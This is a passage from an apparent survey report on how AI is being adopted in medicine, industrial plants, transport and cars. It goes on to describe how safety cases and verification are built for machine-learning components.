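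In radiology, the two largest FDA categories cover image-processing software and together hold 466 of the 1,614 authorisations. *AI in imaging* describes these products as more sophisticated versions of the tools that radiologists already had for enhancing, outlining and displaying images. The main radiology functions differ in how much they leave to the radiologist:

| Function | What the software does | What the clinician does | What an error could do |
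|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing | Cleans or enhances the image | Reads the processed image | Hide or distort a finding before anyone sees it |
| Measurement | Outlines a structure and calculates its size | Accepts or corrects the result | Make a tumour appear stable when it has grown |
| Triage | Sends an alert or moves a scan up the queue | Still reads every scan | Leave an urgent scan waiting |
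| Detection and diagnosis | Marks a suspicious area or scores the likelihood of disease | Decides whether disease is present | Encourage a missed disease or an unnecessary test |

Triage software comes closest to acting by itself, since it can change the order of work before a doctor has looked at the scan. But *AI in imaging* found that manufacturers describe triage tools as unsuitable for primary diagnosis and say that the clinician who receives an alert must still review the full images. If staff follow this, a patient whose stroke the software misses will wait about as long as they would have without it. The wait could be longer if staff begin to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that a scan is not urgent.

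Image processing makes no decisions, but its errors may be harder to notice. A radiologist can see that an outline misses part of the liver, but not that the software has smoothed away a small lesion. In Adelard's terms, this is an undetectable failure. Alshahrani suggests that clinicians may also be less aware of AI inside a scanner than of separate software, though nobody has studied this directly.

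AI can in principle have far more authority than this. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) describes a range from ordering cases before a clinician sees them to interpreting images without a clinician. The most common functions on the FDA's list are near the end with the least authority.

### Australia's register

Australia's medicines and devices regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), first published a list of AI devices in September 2025. *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States* (Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe, 2026) compared it with the FDA's list as both stood on 5 January 2026. Australia had 125 listings and the United States 1,357. Radiology had the most listings in both countries, with 61% in Australia and 77% in the United States.

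The smaller Australian list is also more varied. Treatment planning and support made up 17% of the Australian listings and 8% of the American ones, while software for workflow and information management made up 8% of the Australian listings and 1% of the American ones. But a few products can shift the Australian percentages. The TGA also relies on searches of only product names and stated purposes, supplemented by manufacturers' declarations, so it may miss devices that the FDA's wider search would find.

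The share of devices that do measurement depends heavily on the definition of measurement. Rowe and colleagues put it at 6% of the FDA's list, far below the Dana-Farber figure, because they classified most software that outlines anatomy as image interpretation. Both figures are valid, but a reader comparing them could mistake the difference in definitions for a change in the technology.

The Australian data give only limited independent support for the American pattern, because 71 of the 125 listings also appear on the FDA's list, and the FDA authorised 56 of those first. The TGA can accept evidence of approval by the FDA or European bodies, so a product the FDA has already authorised has a shorter path into Australia. Radiology's lead in Australia may therefore partly reflect its lead in the United States.

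### What hospitals report using

The American Hospital Association surveys every US hospital about the AI it uses. The survey goes to the chief executive, but the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology is supposed to answer it. Among non-federal acute-care hospitals, 58% replied in 2023 and 51% in 2024. Analysts weighted the answers to correct for lower response rates among some kinds of hospital.

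In 2024, 71% of these hospitals reported using predictive AI in their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. Predictive AI here means a model that gives a score or classification, such as a patient's risk of sepsis or the chance that somebody will miss an appointment. The uses below are shares of the hospitals that had any predictive AI:

| Use | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting inpatients' risks, such as sepsis or falls | 92% | About 92% |
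| Identifying high-risk outpatients for follow-up | 78% | 87% |
| Scheduling | 51% | 67% |
| Billing | 36% | 61% |
| Recommending treatments | 43% | 45% |
| Monitoring health, for example through wearable devices | 34% | 33% |

Hospitals' use of predictive AI grew fastest for billing, followed by scheduling. Among all hospitals, including those without predictive AI, the share using it for billing rose from roughly 24% to 43% in one year.

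The survey and the FDA's list hardly overlap. By the Dana-Farber team's count, only three devices on the list worked from electronic health records, yet seven in ten hospitals had predictive models in their records. Most of those models must have come into use without appearing on the list. Half of the hospitals with predictive AI used models they had developed themselves, which a list of marketed products would not include.

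In 2024, 90% of hospitals with the market-leading records-system vendor used predictive AI, compared with 50% of hospitals with any other vendor. The gap had hardly changed since 2023, when the figures were 87% and 48%. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 80% used models from their records vendor and 52% used models from another company.

Hospitals' uses of AI also varied with where they got their models. Among hospitals with models from their records vendor, 53% used AI to recommend treatments, compared with 16% of those that relied only on other sources. AI for billing was less common in the first group (58%) than in the second (73%). The second group's share had been only 13% a year earlier, so hospitals apparently looked beyond their vendor when they wanted help with billing.

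Some of that jump may come from a small number of decisions, because many hospitals belong to chains, and when a chain adopts a billing model, every member can report using it. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in chains used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. Adoption also rose with size, from 59% of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds to 96% of those with 400 or more. The published figures do not separate these influences, so part of the vendor gap could arise because large chains tend to choose the leading vendor.

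The survey defines predictive AI broadly, to include other predictive models as well as machine learning. One example it gives of these other models is APACHE IV, a conventional statistical score for patients in intensive care, so a hospital could count as a user without having any machine learning. The headline figure also excludes hospitals that answered "don't know". Excluding them would raise the figure if they were less likely to have such models.

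The larger gap is that the survey doesn't measure routine use. It asks whether the hospital uses models that display their output in the record, but not how often staff look at the output or act on it. A hospital can answer yes whether its nurses rarely open the screen with the sepsis score or a doctor comes to the bedside after every high score. Most hospitals with predictive AI also said they evaluated at least some of their models, but that is little evidence of use on the wards. The 71% is best read as the share of hospitals that have installed a predictive model, and an upper limit on the share where staff rely on one.

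### Tools that draft visit notes

Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note falls largely outside both counts, so it could become common in clinics without changing either. The hospital survey covered predictive models, and its list of uses did not include writing notes. The FDA's list covers medical devices, and a tool that only writes up a visit is generally not one under US law.

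Mesko states in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or a large language model. This is hard to check against the FDA's list, which has no field for the type of model. In 2025 the agency was still developing ways to identify devices with language models and asked manufacturers to mention such models in their public summaries.

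Note-drafting tools would be a useful test of the three explanations. They promise to save doctors' time and usually need no FDA authorisation, so they should spread early if payback matters most. But a wrong dose in a note can mislead the next doctor who reads it, so if the consequences of errors matter most, the tools should spread later than billing software, or only where doctors check each draft carefully. To distinguish between these explanations, a survey would have to measure what share of visits the software writes up and how much doctors correct, as well as whether the hospital has a licence.

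### Which explanation fits the counts

Of the explanations for where AI started, existing data and installed base have the strongest support. Radiology adopted a common digital format for images in the 1980s and 1990s, decades before other specialties had anything similar, and Lee and Youn consider this one reason for its lead. Scanner manufacturers could then add AI to equipment they already sold. The records vendors had the same advantage with risk scores, and the gap between 90% and 50% is what one would expect if hospitals mostly take what their existing supplier offers. Comparing hospitals of the same size and type but with different vendors would make this evidence much stronger.

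Digital data alone cannot explain where hospitals use AI. Hospitals had electronic bills and appointment books long before 2023, yet only 36% of those with predictive AI used it for billing that year. The later rise to 61% is more consistent with financial payback, because billing models can bring in money and need no approval as medical devices. Part of the growth may reflect how much room each use had to grow, since inpatient prediction was already at 92%. But treatment recommendations had as much room as billing and rose by only two percentage points. The survey did not cover hospitals' savings, so payback remains an inference from the pattern of growth. An exemption from 510(k) would have been a better test, because it would have made some radiology software cheaper to bring to market without changing its hazards.

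The consequence explanation is weakest at accounting for which uses spread first. In 2023, predictions about inpatients were far more common than billing models, even though a sepsis score that misses a deteriorating patient can contribute to a death and a billing error cannot do so directly. Its supporters can again point to human checking, since nurses still watch the patient, but adoption would then depend on how much authority the AI has within a task rather than on the task itself.

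The danger of an error seems to have limited what AI may decide in hospitals more than it has kept AI away from dangerous work. Measurement is much more common than diagnosis on the FDA's list, triage tools leave the reading to a doctor, and fewer than half of the hospitals with predictive AI let it recommend treatments. The effect of danger is hard to separate from other causes, however, because the 510(k) route makes modest functions cheaper to authorise and vendors' customers are much more likely to have treatment recommendations.

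## Reports of AI in plants, railways, aircraft and cars

No industry outside medicine has a register comparable to the FDA's list of AI devices. Evidence about other industries comes from surveys, regulators' reviews and accounts by companies that sell or run the systems. This evidence is strong when it comes from a count of a defined population, such as all the new cars built in a year. It is fair when it comes from a survey of volunteers or from an outsider who has looked at a named site. It is weak when a seller or owner describes its own system, because companies seldom announce the projects they dropped.

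### What British industry told its regulator

The broadest survey is HSE's *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), which collected 247 uses of AI from 14 sectors. An anonymous online survey from August to November 2024 supplied 150 of them, and HSE staff added the rest. The total excludes 47 entries that were duplicates, complaints about AI or wishes for the future. Other bodies regulate nuclear reactors, railways and airliners, so the cases come mostly from haulage, building sites, factories and chemical plants.

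The survey had seven questions. The first was whether the organisation used AI for health and safety, productivity or quality. The others asked for the specific applications, their benefits, the difficulties of introducing them, their risks, how the organisation made sure they were reliable and unbiased, and any further plans. People answered in their own words, and software then matched each description to the most similar category. These were the most common uses among those it could classify:

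| Use | Share of the 247 cases |
|---|---|
| Drafting health and safety documents | 25.1% |
| Spotting people and hazards on site cameras | 10.1% |
| Monitoring drivers, for example for fatigue | 9.3% |
| Inspecting structures by drone | 6.1% |
| Producing training material | 5.3% |
| Predicting maintenance needs | 3.6% |
| Analysing past incidents | 3.2% |

In most of these uses, AI provides information or advice. In one typical case, a company used the language model GPT-4 to write safety documents and reported accuracy above 90%, but named no method of assurance. Managers reviewed every document, and the company did not use the tool for high-risk operations.

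A second, coarser classification put 21% of the cases under control of plant or equipment, more than one would expect if AI is adopted late for control. But this category includes warehouse forklifts, farm machines and the analysis of process data, so the figure does not mean that AI runs a fifth of Britain's dangerous processes. A few of the examples do perform safety functions. One system stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry while a worker is in the danger zone, and others set the fill limits of process vessels and monitor for overpressure.

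The percentages are rough. HSE's *Help shape the future of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and health and safety* (2024) invited examples of AI "being trialled or used", so the figures combine pilots and routine use. HSE recruited respondents mainly through LinkedIn, which probably attracted people with an interest in AI. The two classifications also disagree. Chambers and colleagues describe drone inspection as a kind of maintenance, but drones account for 6.1% of cases in the finer classification, while all maintenance systems account for only 3.6% in the coarser one. A third of the cases also fitted none of the coarser categories.

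The low figure for maintenance prediction is weak evidence that it is rare, because a factory that buys a vibration monitor may not think of it as AI. Among the computer-vision cases, nearly a quarter of respondents did not know what type of AI they had.

In a smaller survey, one in ten health and safety professionals said they actively used AI, while 29% were at the pilot stage (HSM, *AI over-reliance risk grows, warn safety experts*, 2026). The survey came from a training company, so it deserves little weight. HSE has since commissioned a more relevant survey, asking engineers in critical infrastructure and the process industries how they use AI tools in safety-related decisions (HSE, *Health and safety updates*, 2026).

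### Maintenance prediction and document search

Nuclear engineers have studied using neural networks to monitor equipment for decades, but in 2025 the IAEA described the industry's adoption of AI as still at an early stage, with pilot projects and limited deployment. Cost is one reason. Companies that answered a 2021 survey by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reported high upfront costs and benefits that were "neither timely nor guaranteed", according to an NRC summary. They also disagreed about whether their industry was an early adopter or a laggard.

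That survey does not establish how many plants rely on AI tools from day to day. In NEI's *Role of Artificial Intelligence Tools in U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Operations*, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the US industry's trade body, based its reply on a limited set of plant operators and warned against treating it as representative. Later accounts name more applications but do not show how many plants rely on them either. In Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA hosts first AI nuclear symposium*, the head of the IAEA lists predictive maintenance and anomaly detection among current uses. EPRI (2025), the power industry's research institute, presents tools that read analogue gauges from photographs, help with ultrasonic testing and look for defects in concrete from drones.

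AI systems that predict maintenance needs usually leave the decision to an engineer. One example is a pipe-corrosion system by the Japanese engineering company JGC, described in case files on the website of Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency (FDMA). The model learns from past measurements of pipe thickness and from data such as flow, temperature and acidity, then predicts how fast a pipe is corroding. A conventional corrosion calculation can correct the result, and an engineer decides whether to replace the pipe. The most dangerous error is predicting that a wall is thicker than it is, so the developers set a target for keeping that error small. The plant's alarms and interlocks, which block unsafe operations, are separate from the model.

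The best-described case of document search is at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. Its owner, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), bought a search tool called Neutron Enterprise from Atomic Canyon, the maker of the industry-wide assistant. The tool runs on eight graphics processors at the plant, without a cloud connection, so that sensitive documents stay on site. PG&E estimates that its staff spend 15,000 hours a year searching records, or roughly seven or eight full-time jobs.

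The tool came into use more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2024, PG&E said the tool was already in use at the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon* (2024). But the trade publication Utility Dive reported at the time that the initial deployment would begin in early 2025. The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) found that by April 2025 the first users were searching only public regulatory documents. PG&E expected "full deployment" by the third quarter of that year, when more staff would be able to search and summarise the plant's own procedures and reports.

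That second stage matters more for safety because a wrong summary can mislead someone who does not open the procedure itself. If a search fails, a worker can go back to the old databases and paper files. The plant's state-appointed safety committee learned of the project from the press, took part in two fact-finding visits and had no safety concerns about the tool, which was then in an early, limited form.

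Atomic Canyon's assistant for the whole US nuclear fleet went through a six-month pilot before its launch, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. The company claims the launch moves nuclear AI from pilot testing into "everyday operational use". It was also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which it planned to pilot later in the year. That assistant would still give advice, but troubleshooting is closer than document search to a decision about equipment.

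### Railways and aircraft

Railways have automated part of their visual inspection. Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's track, routinely runs inspection trains with cameras that photograph the rails. Software picks out possible faults, such as missing fastening clips, and staff examine the images before a maintenance team acts. The system covers plain track but not switches and crossings, which have a more complicated layout. It was in use before the current wave of neural networks, so it is better evidence about how automated inspection spreads than about recent AI. Deutsche Bahn in Germany has described a similar system for trains, in which camera gates photograph them as they enter a depot and software marks possible damage.

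In both cases the software only advises, but its errors matter more if the railway sends out fewer people on foot, as with the pump model. The equipment that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track remains conventional. Most driverless metros, some of which have run on closed tracks since the 1980s, also use conventional control, so they are highly autonomous but are not examples of embedded AI.

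Aviation follows much the same pattern, and nearly all the evidence comes from the companies involved. Since 2017, Airbus has offered airlines Skywise, a data service that includes forecasts of component faults for use in maintenance. Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, has reported that its Maastricht centre routinely uses machine learning to predict the routes flights will take. Planners use the predictions to see where traffic will build up, while controllers still keep aircraft apart.

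In 2019 the British air-traffic company NATS tested cameras and image recognition at Heathrow, where low cloud can hide the runway from the control tower. The software was meant to alert controllers when a landing aircraft had left the runway, so that they could clear the next one to land. NATS ran the trial alongside normal operations and did not let controllers rely on the software. If they did rely on it, its advice would be high-consequence, because a false "clear" could contribute to a collision.

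Cockpit assistance is at an earlier stage. Airbus reported in 2023 that it had tested a system called DragonFly on an A350 test aircraft. The system could divert and land the aircraft if the crew were incapacitated, and it helped pilots to taxi. DragonFly was a demonstrator, and airlines did not use it on passenger flights.

### A learned controller on a distillation column

The most fully described case of AI acting directly on a dangerous process comes from a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR when the project began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa, which makes industrial control equipment, supplied the AI.

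The plant purifies butadiene in a tall distillation column, which separates the substances in a heated mixture by their boiling points. These boiling points are close together, so the liquid level has to stay steady to maintain product quality. Another aim was to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, to save steam. These aims conflict, and sudden changes in outside temperature from rain or snow can make them harder to balance. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

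Conventional controllers ran much of the rest of the plant. The most common type adjusts a valve according to how far a measurement is from its target, but it works poorly when several disturbances occur at once. ENEOS deliberately kept the control loops that worked well and looked for one that still needed human operators.

Yokogawa used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually comes to prefer the actions that score well. Trial and error on a real column would have been dangerous, so the training took place on a simulator. The project then went through several stages:

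- Engineers built a simulated plant, and the program learned on it how to move the valves.
- They compared the resulting controller with past operating data, including its response when problems had occurred, and then with live data. Experienced operators judged its instructions. If the engineers could not explain its behaviour or see an energy benefit, they went back to training.
- For six months the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system.
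- Finally, the controller moved the valves itself.

For the last stage, the companies used fixed rules to bound the controller's outputs. The FDMA case file on the earlier advisory version specifies a range within the equipment's safe operating limits. The existing alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown equipment stayed active. Operators could switch the AI off and return to ordinary control, and the plant had prepared responses in case the AI malfunctioned.

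Yokogawa (2022) announced that the trial ran for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Before the trial, somebody had adjusted the valves every 15 minutes. The companies reported that nobody had to take over from the AI and that all the product met its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that the AI moved the valves in ways the operators had not thought of, and that several of them phoned to ask whether they could stop it.

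The plant then shut down for scheduled maintenance, and the AI resumed control afterwards. Yokogawa (2023) announced in March that ENEOS had formally adopted the AI after almost a year. It had kept the column stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and had used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than manual control had. The 40% saving does not apply to the whole plant. In 2026 an ENEOS manager told a Yokogawa conference that the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without any problem caused by the model.

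The companies' accounts differ on whether the AI control model stayed in use after the maintenance shutdown. The 2023 announcement lists as a benefit that "the same AI control model" could remain in use afterwards. Yokogawa's later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after that shutdown. The two statements may refer to different changes, but a safety assessor would want to know whether a model kept working after the plant changed or had to be replaced.

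Almost everything known about this case comes from the supplier and its customer. Control Global's article was produced with Yokogawa's support. The case file is on a government website but is less independent than that suggests. The file gives examples for a Japanese guideline on the reliability of AI in plants, which FDMA's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* summarises. The project's leaders at the two companies had both served on the committee that wrote the guideline. A government safety programme also subsidised the trial.

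If the report is accurate, four trouble-free years on one column are good evidence that the controller is useful, but weaker evidence about rare failures. If model-related problems occurred at random at a steady rate, four years without one would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average of one about every 16 months. As with the AI that adjusts the cooling pump's speed, the plant can tolerate this uncertainty because the interlocks do not depend on the AI.

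The case also fits the installed-base explanation. The plant already ran on a Yokogawa control system, so Yokogawa could connect its AI to equipment it knew. Yokogawa began selling the technology as a service in February 2023, and ENEOS wanted to try it on other processes. However, routine use on one column shows only that the technology was adopted there, not whether it has spread.

### Cars with and without drivers

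Much better figures are available for cars. Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when sensors detect an imminent collision. In December 2023 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, announced that 20 carmakers had each fitted it to at least 95% of the light vehicles they built for the US market in the year to August 2023. A partnership in which carmakers share data with the US government studied 14 driver-assistance features in model-year 2023 vehicles. Five of them, including lane-departure warning, were on more than 90% of vehicles, and ten were on more than half.

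These figures are shares of new vehicles, but the average car on American roads is more than 12 years old. Drivers can also switch off some features. Not every system uses machine learning, since radar alone can detect a car ahead, although camera systems generally use neural networks to recognise pedestrians and vehicles. The figures still cover nearly a whole market, which none of the industrial sources can do.

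Emergency braking does not fit easily with the idea that protective uses come last. It acts without asking the driver, and preventing a collision is a safety function, so it resembles the AI trip more than the maintenance model. Unlike the trip, which replaced an existing safeguard, emergency braking adds one. If it misses a pedestrian, the driver is still supposed to brake. The new hazards are needless braking, which can cause a crash from behind, and drivers who pay less attention because they expect the car to prevent a collision. Public pressure also helped the system spread. US carmakers had promised to fit it in a voluntary agreement, and the European Union has required it on all new cars since July 2024.

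Driverless taxis now run as a routine commercial service, with nobody at the wheel to catch a mistake that could kill a passenger or a pedestrian. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six metropolitan areas in February 2026. The Chinese company Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025. Both figures come from the companies themselves, but California also requires operators to report their trips, so outsiders can check part of the total. Both services were growing quickly, so these figures will soon be out of date.

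Driverless taxis entered regular service before AI had become common in the control of factories and power stations, which is the reverse of what we would expect if low-autonomy uses come first. That order still holds within the car industry, where driver assistance was in tens of millions of vehicles before driverless taxis became a regular service. The taxi fleets are also still tiny compared with the number of ordinary cars. The companies restrict their vehicles to an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as particular streets and weather. A single crash also kills far fewer people than an accident at a chemical plant might.

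The first point is sound, but it justifies the order only within one industry. The order fails across industries, because driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, while the Yokkaichi controller operates two valves behind interlocks. A distillation column can also be shut down to a safe state, whereas a car that stops may be in the path of a lorry. Crash rates, which come later, are a better guide to the taxis' danger than their autonomy is.

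Available data and financial payback explain the adoption of driverless taxis better than the consequences of error do. Test fleets recorded a great deal of driving before the services opened to the public, and removing the driver eliminates one of a taxi company's largest costs. At Yokkaichi, by contrast, an operator watches a whole section of the plant, so automating two valves reduces the operator's work but doesn't eliminate the job. The danger of driving errors still made the taxis slow to develop and limits where they can go.

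### Language models near industrial controls

Industrial sites have so far used language models mainly for search and drafting. The next step would be to connect the models to operational technology, the computers and equipment that run physical processes. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out a series of steps by itself, could then change settings as well as recommend changes.

In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and agencies from several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers machine learning, language models and agents. The agencies advise against using language models to make safety decisions. They recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI instead of giving the AI a standing connection into it, so that someone who breaks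 into the AI system does not also reach the controls. They also want people to remain responsible for decisions, and plants to have a way to keep running safely if the AI fails. The guidance is not legally binding, and it does not show how many sites follow it.

The suppliers and operators quoted here are nearly as cautious in public. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant "right now". PG&E calls its tool a copilot, not a decision-maker. Both companies leave room for wider use, though, and executives told Utility Dive that the tool could eventually play a more direct role in building and operating plants. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society doubts that a plant would stop at one narrow use. ENEOS required that the AI never be the only safety barrier. Its AI is a specialised program that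 controls two valves, so four years of experience with it do not transfer to a language model.

Nuclear regulators are preparing for uses of AI beyond document search. In a paper exercise for a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, participants worked through a mock safety case for AI that monitors a plant in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides in October 2024 and found them generally sufficient for AI, though some areas may need clarification. The Markup describes a less reassuring report for the NRC from the same month, whose investigators found fewer than 100 gaps in the rules but no practical AI standards from elsewhere that could help fill them.

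The table puts the main cases side by side.

| Use | Authority | Stage and scale | Quality of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting safety documents in British industry | Drafts for people to check | 25.1% of 247 reported cases, pilots and routine use mixed | Fair: volunteers and regulator's staff |
| Maintenance prediction in nuclear plants | Advice | Some use, no reliable count | Weak: general statements by industry bodies |
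| Document search at Diablo Canyon | Advice | One plant, limited first stage in April 2025 | Fair: independent reporting and committee visits |
| Document search across the US nuclear fleet | Advice | On offer after a six-month pilot, extent of use unknown | Weak: seller |
| Track inspection in Britain | Advice, reviewed by staff | Routine on plain track | Weak: owner |
| Route prediction at Maastricht | Advice to planners | Routine at one centre | Weak: owner |
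| Runway monitoring at Heathrow | Advice to controllers | Trial in 2019 | Weak: owner |
| Emergency diversion and landing by Airbus | Control of the aircraft | Test flights | Weak: manufacturer |
| Distillation column at Yokkaichi | Limited control of two valves | One column, routine for over four years | Weak: seller and owner |
| Automatic emergency braking | Brakes without approval in an emergency | At least 95% of new US light vehicles from 20 carmakers | Strong: nearly the whole market |
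| Driverless taxis | Full control within set areas | Routine, over 400,000 rides a week at Waymo in February 2026 | Fair: company figures, partly reported to a regulator |
| AI for real-time nuclear monitoring | Not settled | Paper exercise by regulators and other experts | Fair: account of the exercise, no deployment |

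## Verification before deployment and the safety case

The Yokkaichi controller passed several rounds of checks before it moved a valve. These checks produced evidence, but somebody still had to argue that the evidence was sufficient for that use. A safety case sets out this argument so that other people can challenge it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and arguments that link the two. For example, "The robot stops before it touches anyone" is a claim, a test log is evidence, and the argument has to explain why the test conditions resemble those in the factory.

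### A safety case for a person detector

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out the University of York's method for building a safety case around a learned component. It has six stages, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. Adelard also assumes fixed models in most of its analysis, because the owner of a model that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change is safe.

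*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot arm that workers approach to load and unload parts. A neural network uses three-dimensional sensor data to estimate whether anything has entered an inner or outer zone. If something occupies more than 0.1% of the inner zone, the arm stops. If something occupies only the outer zone, which extends 0.3 to 0.6 metres beyond the table, the arm slows to 70% of its normal speed. Workers triggered these responses repeatedly in a real factory, but the developers call the monitor a research prototype and not a certified safety system. The six AMLAS stages show what a certifiable version would need.

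In the first stage, scoping, engineers decide how much protection the network must provide against the hazards already identified for the whole machine, such as the arm striking a worker. If a conventional light curtain also stops the arm, they have less to prove about the network. A person can also count as a fallback, provided the engineers allow for automation bias. In *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), the risk assessment for an orchard vehicle called for Performance Level d or e, depending on how much time people would spend nearby. These are the two highest of five levels for machinery, and level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers finish scoping with a description of the machine and its surroundings, and a requirement such as "when any part of a person enters the inner zone, the detector reports it within 0.2 seconds".

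The developers then turn this into safety requirements they can measure on a model. Hawkins and colleagues distinguish performance, such as detecting people with at least 93% accuracy, from robustness, such as detecting them in any posture and in the expected range of lighting. Accuracy alone is a poor target because it mixes missed people with false alarms. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a machine that exactly meets them and see whether anyone gets hurt. The results are the evidence from the second stage.

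Such a simulation might well show that 93% is too low. Hawkins and colleagues suggest taking the majority result from several images. If the network is right about each image 80% of the time, the majority of five images is right 94% of the time, provided the errors are independent. But a worker half hidden behind a pallet stays half hidden in all five images, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

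The third stage is data management. The data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the robot, this means recordings from a sensor at the right height, with people who crouch, kneel and carry boxes, correct labels, and enough examples of each situation. The orchard vehicle's laser sensor worked well at detecting high-visibility vests within four metres, but could not detect them when something covered the reflective strips. There can be many combinations of conditions to consider. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 43 road signs, seven kinds of weather, seven times of day and eight degrees of obstruction give 16,856 combinations. Labels also need care. One eye-scan model made 30% fewer errors after its developers stopped labelling scans by a majority vote of three specialists and instead had the specialists settle their disagreements.

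The developers divide the data into one set for building the model, one for their own tests and one for independent verification. The people who collect the verification set look for realistic cases that could break the model. The developers must not see this set, because they could then fix those particular cases without fixing the underlying weakness. This stage produces a justification of the data requirements, a log of how people collected and altered the data, and a validation report that explains any gaps.

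During training, the developers build several candidate models and test them on the second data set. They log why they chose a type of model, its settings and its detection threshold. With a lower threshold, the model misses fewer people but stops the robot unnecessarily more often. A reviewer can use the log and the internal test results to see how the developers balanced these two errors.

People who are sufficiently independent of the developers then verify the model. Each safety requirement needs at least one test or mathematical proof, and the results have to be meaningful to a safety engineer. For example, knowing that the model detects kneeling workers in poor light is more useful than knowing its average score.

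In the last stage, engineers install the model on its real hardware and test the complete machine in realistic scenarios, such as a worker stepping out from behind a pallet while the arm is at full speed. They can also run the model alongside a certified scanner that still controls when the machine stops. Simulation is a weaker substitute for testing the real machine, partly because simulations of laser sensors often leave out reflections. Engineers then list the errors they expect from the model and show how the rest of the machine would detect and tolerate them, for example with runtime monitors. The test results and the error list complete the safety case.

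### What a complete case looks like

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images unlike the training data, and a set of rules excludes physical impossibilities such as flying pedestrians. The car brakes only if a detected pedestrian passes both checks.

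The team identified two hazards. Missing a pedestrian could be fatal, but the driver can still brake, so the team rated this hazard's controllability as high. Braking for no reason could also be fatal, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The team limited the operational design domain to a rural road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, no other traffic and a top speed of 70 km/h.

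On the developers' own test images, the combined networks had a missed-pedestrian rate of 0.31% within 50 metres, well below the permitted 7%. The detector alone had a false detection rate of 0.42% per image, above the permitted 0.1%. Adding the anomaly detector cut this to 0.012% but slightly increased the missed-pedestrian rate. On independent verification data, the false detection rate was 0.21% without the anomaly detector and 0.015% with it.

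The detector often misses partly hidden pedestrians, a serious weakness that is not visible in the averages. Only 778 of the 139,526 test images showed such pedestrians. The detector found 78% of these pedestrians, and 76% after the anomaly check. These images account for 169 of the 191 pedestrians it missed in the whole test set. If partly hidden pedestrians were ten times as common on a real road, the same network would have a far higher miss rate. A reviewer can at least discover this weakness if the safety case reports results by situation.

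The system tests also covered few of the possible combinations. The pedestrian scenarios varied in position, distance, clothing, speed and direction, which gave 2,430 combinations. Borg and colleagues chose 25 so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. This is an efficient way to find faults that depend on two factors, but it can miss faults that depend on three.

Borg and colleagues conclude that the evidence is sufficient for their narrow domain. It would not justify fitting SMIRK to a car. They note that images without pedestrians are especially limited in value when they come from a simulator, because the simulated world contains so few of the objects that might confuse a detector. The case also shows how much work assurance takes, since AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence even for a detector that works only in ideal conditions.

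*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning, the type of learning behind the Yokkaichi controller, using a delivery vehicle as its example. One difficulty is that the data and training stages overlap, because the reward influences which situations the program explores and therefore which data it learns from. The team had not yet tested the method on a physical robot. A German project for a driverless regional train starts from known weaknesses of AI instead. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) applies this approach to the component that finds the track in camera images. Engineers turn each concern, such as wrong labels, unrealistic synthetic images or lack of robustness, into requirements they can check, and collect evidence for each requirement. This makes familiar weaknesses harder to overlook, but a list of known concerns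 cannot include a hazard that nobody has thought of.

### Proving a property of a neural network

Testing checks a neural network on one input at a time, while formal verification can prove a property for a whole region of inputs. The engineer defines an input region R and a set S of safe outputs, then tries to prove that the network's output N(x) is in S for every x in R. A solver searches for a counterexample, an x in R whose output lies outside S. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds.

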